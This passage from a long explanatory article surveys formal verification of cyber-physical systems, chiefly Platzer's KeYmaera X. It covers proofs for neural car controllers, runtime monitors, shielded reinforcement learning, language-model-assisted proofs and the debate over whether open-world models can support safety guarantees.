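The method's reach is still modest. The largest networks they verified had 270 units, and the worst-case running time doubles with each extra unit. They say a shortage of safe networks is holding up further case studies. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) point out in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, which Platzer did not co-write, that guarantees like VerSAILLE's treat the network's arithmetic as exact and ignore rounding errors. VeriPhy closed this gap for monitors.

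### No crashes in a thousand tests

In 2025 Enguerrand Prebet, Samuel Teuber and Platzer applied all of these techniques to a neural network that drives a car on a motorway. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* proves an envelope safe for a single lane with one other car, either ahead or behind. The proof allows reaction time and braking force to vary within limits and holds for a trip of any length, but it does not cover lane changes. The network observes up to five cars, so checking it required the further assumption that each extra car ahead is faster than the one behind it.

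They first found that the simulator did not match its written specification. In some situations the "brake" action made the car speed up. They switched to a different setting and trained a new network, which was still unsafe. They traced this partly to the simulator, where cars in front almost never braked hard, so the network had little training in responding to hard braking.

They then trained a smaller network, with other cars braking hard more often and at least 80% of the starting positions leaving the car able to avoid a crash. The car did not crash in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car. But the verifier found 11,059 regions in which the network chose an unsafe action, and replaying one example from each region produced thousands of crashes.

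| | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car | 996 | 0 |
| Unsafe regions found | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time to find them | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Crashes on replay, normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes on replay, car ahead brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

(In the thousand-run test the original network also had to cope with weaker brakes.)

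The random tests missed the problem because they rarely started from situations where the network fails. A small number of the replayed crashes were caused by the simulator, not the network. In 181 runs in normal traffic and 40 behind a braking car, the car crashed even under full braking, which the proof rules out. The simulator had calculated motion in steps that were too coarse, and these crashes disappeared with finer steps.

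The envelope was a success, but the attempt to prove a network safe failed twice. Run-time protection worked much better. Either a VeriPhy-style monitor or Justified Speculative Control cut the original network's crashes from 996 to none and tripled its average reward behind a braking car. All of this took place in simulation, and the simulator departed from the model so often that the team had to relax the model monitor, which would otherwise have switched off the protection most of the time.

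### Why a computer cannot simply do the proofs

No algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether it is safe. Hybrid programs can express any ordinary computer program, so a hybrid program could run one and then drive a car into a truck. The car is safe exactly when the ordinary program never finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it finishes.

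This means that no automatic method will always succeed, although a particular car can still be proved safe. Even the parts of a proof that a computer can decide can take a very long time. A standard method for the arithmetic left at the end of a proof has a worst-case running time that grows like 2 to the power of 2ⱽ, where V is the number of variables. This expression equals 256 for three variables and more than four billion for five.

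People therefore have to help. For the 2019 ground robot, they intervened 279 times in the safety proof and 589 times in the proof that the robot can reach its waypoint. KeYmaera X filled in the remaining 280,000 or so steps. Most of the interventions only simplified formulas, but finding the invariants took what Bohrer and colleagues call "human ingenuity". Kabra, Laurent, Platzer and colleagues acknowledge in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) that some steps are undecidable in general and that the need for experts has been a bottleneck for wider use.

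A proof can be reused, which is the main compensation for the effort it takes. The robot proof leaves reaction time, braking power and tolerance as symbols, so it applies to any vehicle that fits the model.

### An outsider reuses a proof

Daisuke Ishii of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, who is not in Platzer's group, tested this on Autoware, an open-source driving system that companies use on real roads. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), Ishii slightly changed the 2019 robot model and checked whether Autoware's steering and speed control stayed within it.

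Ishii could reuse the model, but he had to prove both theorems again because the original proofs relied on commands that recent releases of KeYmaera X no longer include. He could still follow the original proofs' structure. The theorems were still true, but after seven years the scripts that proved them no longer worked. Enthusiasts for verification seldom mention this problem, and a manufacturer that has to maintain a safety case for decades would need to budget for it.

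Ishii then ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, using two simulators, and divided the recordings into thousands of short stretches, each leading to one waypoint. With a tolerance of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed, Autoware met all the model's conditions and reached the waypoint in 84% of stretches in the simpler simulator and 77% in the more detailed one. In every stretch where it met the conditions, it reached the waypoint.

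That last result is encouraging, but it does not follow from the proof, which shows only that some series of permitted choices reaches the waypoint. The monitoring also happened after the drives, so it could not have prevented anything. Still, the study shows that someone outside the group can apply the method to software of practical size.

### Handing the proof to a language model

Automated methods can now do some of the work that used to need an expert. In 2024 Aditi Kabra, Jonathan Laurent, Stefan Mitsch and Platzer published CESAR, a method for synthesising control envelopes. An engineer supplies the possible actions, the equations of motion and the safety requirement, and CESAR looks for the conditions under which each action is safe. For the car and the truck, this means finding condition C without a person first getting stuck in a proof.

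The 2026 paper by Kabra and colleagues goes further by using a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5. The model writes an analysis of the problem, then proposes a proof script, which KeYmaera X runs. If the script fails, the model summarises what went wrong and tries again. A mistaken script, like any faulty search strategy, wastes time and money but cannot get a false statement certified.

They tried this on five problems that KeYmaera X could not solve automatically. One concerns a forest department that has to keep populations of predators and prey above a minimum. It can add animals only at unpredictable intervals, which may be arbitrarily long. The populations follow the equations

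x′ = ax − bxy and y′ = dxy − gy

where x is the number of prey, y is the number of predators, and a, b, d and g are positive constants. The trick is to bring the prey to g/d and the predators to a/b. Both rates of change are then zero, so the populations stay put however long the next interval lasts. The language model found this strategy and turned it into a valid proof script of 49 lines.

| | Existing automation | Language model, reduced version | Language model, full version |
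|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs found | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Control envelopes synthesised | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The reduced version for proofs received the full history of failed attempts instead of a summary. The reduced version for synthesis had no access to the language-model prover and could not select which earlier guess to revise.

Each proof cost between about $6 and $16 in language model fees. One of them, about a nuclear power plant's cooling system, had taken a human expert three days and took the language model less than an hour and a half. The only task that failed, synthesising an envelope for the same cooling system, did so after using up its $10 budget.

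Five problems chosen by the researchers are a small sample, and "three days" is one person's anecdote. But GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so these results probably understate what is possible now. The old complaint that such proofs need too many expert hours is now much weaker. In all five cases, however, people had already decided what to prove by writing the equations and the safety requirement.

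## What if the model, the sensors or the safety requirement is wrong?

Platzer accepts that a correct proof can be useless. He told Muehlhauser in 2014 that a mistaken model of how the world moves would leave his group with "a true, undeniable proof, which just does not apply to reality". The group might also have written down the wrong safety property. He therefore distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). A proof settles verification, but for validation someone has to compare the model with the actual machine, and the safety requirement with what people want from it.

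### Corners that move

The ground robot that collided with obstacles in its trial run used a controller from outside Platzer's group. At first this controller treated every obstacle as stationary and relied on fast sensing. The group recommended allowing for moving obstacles, but the robot still collided because the software now treated other agents as able to move and walls as fixed. Something can rush out from behind a corner before the robot sees it, so the robot has to treat the corner itself as if it could move. The developers confirmed that partly hidden obstacles had been causing the collisions.

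The group's own controller already handled this case, although nobody had planned it. A month earlier, postdocs had complained that it was too cautious because it avoided narrow doorways. This baffled Platzer at first, but then he realised that the controller was correct. In the model, an obstacle could move anywhere, so the proof worked only if the controller kept clear of places where one might suddenly appear. Industrial partners later told him that it was not too cautious for their purposes. It slowed down when cutting a corner and sped up when it had more room.

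The attempt at a proof exposed the faulty assumption only because the model included obstacles the robot could not see. If the model had assumed that the robot could see every obstacle, the proof would have succeeded and the robot would still have crashed. The proof also needed a maximum speed for obstacles, and logic cannot confirm that real obstacles will never exceed it.

### When the car leaves the model

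A situation is off-model when the real system behaves differently from the model in the proof. Justified Speculative Control then lifts its restrictions on the learner. A refined version also rewards the learner for reducing the difference between the model's predictions and the sensor readings. This encourages the learner to return to states that the model describes, but does not guarantee that it will get there safely.

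Fulton and Platzer tried this on a simulated cruise control, in which one car follows another and can accelerate, brake or hold its relative speed. They occasionally moved the two cars 2 units closer together so that the simulation no longer matched the model. After 100,000 training steps with a 5% chance of such a shift, they ran the learned policy from 12,848 starting states.

| | Ordinary learner | Justified Speculative Control |
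|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 10,561 | 5 |
| Lost the car in front | 2,242 | 12,359 |
| Followed steadily | 45 | 484 |

The protected car crashed much less often, but mostly because it fell far behind, where it is hard to hit anything. The reward for returning to the model made little difference. In a separate comparison, it reduced the number of crashing states from 3 to 2 when the chance of a shift was 5%, and from 41 to 34 when it was 50%.

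Fulton later criticized the method. In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), Fulton, Hunt and colleagues wrote that the reward seems to work when errors are small and intermittent, but called it "not a particularly principled approach". They wanted the system to identify why its prediction failed, correct the model and derive new control rules with a new proof.

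### Two guesses about the brakes

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) partly addresses this problem with an algorithm called model update learning. It starts with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The learner may take only actions that every remaining model permits. After each action, the algorithm discards any model whose monitor detects a mismatch with what happened.

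Suppose the car approaching the truck has brakes that slow it by either 5 or 4 metres per second squared, and nobody knows which. At 20 metres per second, it needs a gap of 54.35 metres to accelerate for half a second if the brakes are strong, and about 65.4 metres if they are weak. If the gap is 60 metres, the car may not accelerate, because the brakes might be weak, but it may brake under either model. If it brakes for half a second and slows to 17.5 metres per second, the weak-brake model is wrong, because it predicted 18. The gap is now about 50.6 metres, and the strong-brake model requires only 43.2 metres at this speed, so the car may accelerate. If the weak-brake model had not been ruled out, the car would need 51.8 metres and would have to wait.

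The safety theorem assumes that one of the candidate models is accurate. That model's monitor never fails, so the algorithm never discards the model and always applies its restrictions. Wrong candidates can make the car needlessly cautious but not unsafe. The theorem also assumes that at least one action satisfies the restrictions of all the remaining models, which may not hold if the models differ sharply.

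An active version of the algorithm picks safe actions to help rule out a model, as the braking test did. Fulton and Platzer also wrote transformations that change a model and its proof together, for instance by adding a disturbance or making a stationary obstacle move in a circle, so engineers don't have to write every candidate model by hand.

They tested the algorithm on cruise control again, this time with a car that responded to commands more or less strongly than expected. Over 1,000 simulated training episodes, it had no safety violations and earned more reward than Justified Speculative Control, which crashed 204 times. However, the candidate models were chosen to include the true one, so the experiment confirms the theorem but doesn't test whether engineers can draw up a good enough list of models for a real road.

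If observations refute every candidate model, the safety guarantee no longer holds. In their 2018 conference paper, Fulton and Platzer suggest falling back on an unproved model as a last resort. Platzer wrote in 2019 that no analysis will help, and "magic is needed instead", if all the assumptions are completely wrong.

### Learning how good the brakes are

The model may describe the brakes only crudely, as achieving anything from 4 to 5, and a noisy speedometer may not distinguish 17.5 from 18. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* deals with both problems. An engineer proves a shield safe for every value of an unknown quantity within some bounds, and the machine narrows those bounds as it collects measurements.

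Suppose the engineer knows only that the brakes achieve at least 4, and that each measurement of their strength has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. For a one-in-a-million risk of being wrong, n independent readings support a lower bound of

average − 4.75 × 0.3/√n.

If the average is 5, a single reading supports a bound of only 3.6, which is worse than what the engineer already knew. A hundred readings support a bound of 4.86, which reduces the gap the car needs before accelerating, when travelling at 20 metres per second, from 65.4 metres to about 55.6.

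Every such estimate uses up part of a safety budget, a total probability of error ε that the engineer fixes in advance. The theorem guarantees that the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop improving but remain in force. The learner can decide when to use the budget, but must choose which readings to average without seeing their values. Otherwise it could keep only the favorable ones.

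The theorem still assumes that the equations are right for some value of the unknowns and that the measurement errors follow the stated distribution. A sensor that always reads a little too high would violate the second assumption, and averaging more readings would not remove the error.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems, one of them in two versions. The figures below are averages over three runs, and rewards are comparable only within a row. Neither the fixed shield nor the adaptive one allowed any crashes.

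| Task | Training crashes, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train crossing one hill repeatedly | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on irregular slopes, little sensor noise | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on regular slopes, more sensor noise | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
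| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Adapting the shield therefore recovered much of the performance lost with a fixed, pessimistic one. The robot gained most. It never learned to cross the river with the fixed shield, but with the adaptive one it learned to approach the bank, switch on its lamp and search for the bridge.

### What the camera sees

These methods depend on the car having a roughly accurate position for the truck. In his 2019 paper, Platzer writes that proofs can reduce the safety-relevant control error to zero, but only if sensor errors stay within known bounds, and that the picture is "not so rosy on the sensing side".

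Once someone has established the bounds, they are easy to use. Suppose the measured distance can be wrong by up to 2 metres and the measured speed by up to 1 metre per second. At a measured speed of 20 metres per second, the controller has to use 21 in its calculation and subtract 2 metres from the measured gap to the truck. With the stronger brakes, it may then accelerate only if the measured gap exceeds 61.15 metres, instead of 54.35.

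Platzer calls showing that the errors stay within 2 metres and 1 metre per second "the true challenge". Engineers can measure a radar's range error on a test track. But if a neural network fails to recognise a truck at all, the error can't be expressed in metres, because the controller has no detected truck to avoid.

Fulton and colleagues tried to connect images to proofs in the video game *Road Runner*. Their program found dangerous objects by comparing the screen with stored pictures, then applied a safety monitor to the objects' positions. They acknowledged that this did not show how to make the recognition reliable.

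More recent work on verified perception replaces the camera with a mathematical model that generates images. A verifier calculates which images could arise from a range of physical states, which actions the controller might take in response, and which states could follow. It repeats this calculation step by step to determine whether the system can reach an unsafe state.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) builds the images from separate objects and calculates bounds for every pixel. It demonstrates the method on three standard control exercises, including balancing a pole on a cart. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a learned image generator and adds a braking task in the driving simulator CARLA. A wide range of positions produces a very wide range of images, which makes the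 bounds on the controller's actions too loose to be useful, so the method splits up the range of states. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) allows the same physical state to produce many different images, and calculates bounds that cover all of them.

This is progress since 2018, when Fulton and Platzer could point mainly to proofs that small changes to an image would not alter a network's answer. But the new guarantees apply only to images from a generator. Someone still has to show that the generator covers everything a real camera might record in rain, glare or darkness, which is very close to establishing the bound Platzer asked for.

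### An optimal design that nobody wanted

Even with a perfect model and perfect sensors, engineers can ask for the wrong thing. The designers of the aircraft system ACAS X used an optimisation method that chooses the advice with the best expected score. Preventing collisions had to count most, but the designers also had to decide how heavily to penalise unnecessary manoeuvres and what to assume about pilots and other aircraft. Platzer told Muehlhauser that even after skilled people had worked carefully on the system for years, he had seen an interim version that was "optimal" and yet "just not what anybody would want". He did not explain what was wrong with it, but said that it would not fly.

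The truck example has the same weakness. It requires only that the car stay behind the truck. A car that stops dead on a motorway meets this requirement, even if another vehicle then hits it from behind. So does a car in a model whose conditions contradict each other, because that car can never move. KeYmaera X could produce correct proofs that both cars meet the requirement.

Platzer recommends checking a model by trying to prove mundane properties it should have, as chip designers do. An engineer might prove that the car can reach a point near the truck and that braking never makes the car go faster. The second check is worthwhile because the "brake" action in the motorway simulator sometimes sped the car up.

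Platzer also endorses the computer scientist John Rushby's proposal to track every assumption and conclusion meticulously. In Platzer's experience, inadequate assumptions do the most harm when nobody has stated them. Both remedies are sensible, but they depend on people thinking of the right properties to check and noticing their own assumptions. The developers of the colliding robot, for example, had not noticed that they were making an assumption about corners.

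### Can anyone model an open world?

Muehlhauser raised a more basic objection with Platzer, taken from a 1999 position paper by Levitt. Levitt argued that robots on roads and in homes will meet objects and events that nobody can model in advance, and that stopping whenever this happens won't be practical, or even safe. Levitt concluded that robots would need decision theory, which weighs the possible outcomes of each action by their likelihood and value.

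Platzer agreed about the uncertainty but disagreed with the conclusion. Decision theory needs a model of the robot's initial beliefs, another of how perception changes them and a third of how undesirable each action is. He found the argument that "the cure to using models is to use more models" inconclusive. He added that a correct decision is no use if it comes half an hour late, which is one reason to prove beforehand which responses are safe.

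This answers Levitt's proposal well, but it leaves most of the objection unanswered, because showing that the alternative also needs models doesn't show that anyone has an adequate one. The example of the robot at the doorway suggests a better answer. Its model set only a maximum speed for whatever might come round a corner, and didn't list the people, dogs and trolleys that might appear. A model this loose can cover many things that nobody foresaw, as long as the robot's task allows it to be cautious.

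The same dispute has since arisen over AI in general. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which proposed combining a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules, and that even with such rules it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the initial conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that one proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

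Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions, because he expects much more powerful adversaries and more mathematically sophisticated AI within a decade. Stronger adversaries are a reason to want guarantees, and AI that is better at mathematics is a reason to expect proofs to become easier to produce, but neither shows that the models will be accurate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) takes a middle position. It describes formal verification as a complete guarantee "given specified assumptions", and says that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

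Much of this does not affect Platzer's narrower claim about cars, aircraft and robots. To prove that a car can stop, an engineer needs a reliable lower limit on its braking, not a complete theory of rubber and asphalt. The biological examples are irrelevant to that claim. Dickson's point about initial conditions does apply, because a car can misjudge where a truck is. Omohundro also has a suggestion that fits Platzer's subject better, which is that manufacturers of self-driving vehicles should provide safety certificates that a computer can check, based on formal models of each level of the system. Outsiders could then at least examine the assumptions.

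The most damaging criticism for Platzer comes from researchers who work on similar methods. Fulton and colleagues list three assumptions that fail in real autonomous systems: that the machine already has the locations of the relevant objects, that its designers know what other agents might do, and that the equations of motion are accurate enough. Delgrange (2026) similarly argues in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that the assumptions behind shielding and related techniques "collapse" in open-ended settings, where guarantees matter most.

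Neither paper abandons models, and that is the best reply available. Delgrange wants the machine to keep measuring how well its model matches reality and to adjust its confidence in the proof accordingly. One technique he builds on accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under every plausible model, which is close to what Fulton and Platzer did in 2019. His proposal is still a research agenda. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) recommends using several kinds of evidence. Worst-case proofs give strong assurance, probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems but can miss rare events, and testing remains crucial even though it guarantees nothing.

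Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that finds a rarely used shortcut. Its model predicts that the route is safe, but only because the robot has never been there when forklifts were passing. A model monitor could detect the mistake once a forklift behaved in a way the model ruled out, but by then the robot might already be in the forklift's path.
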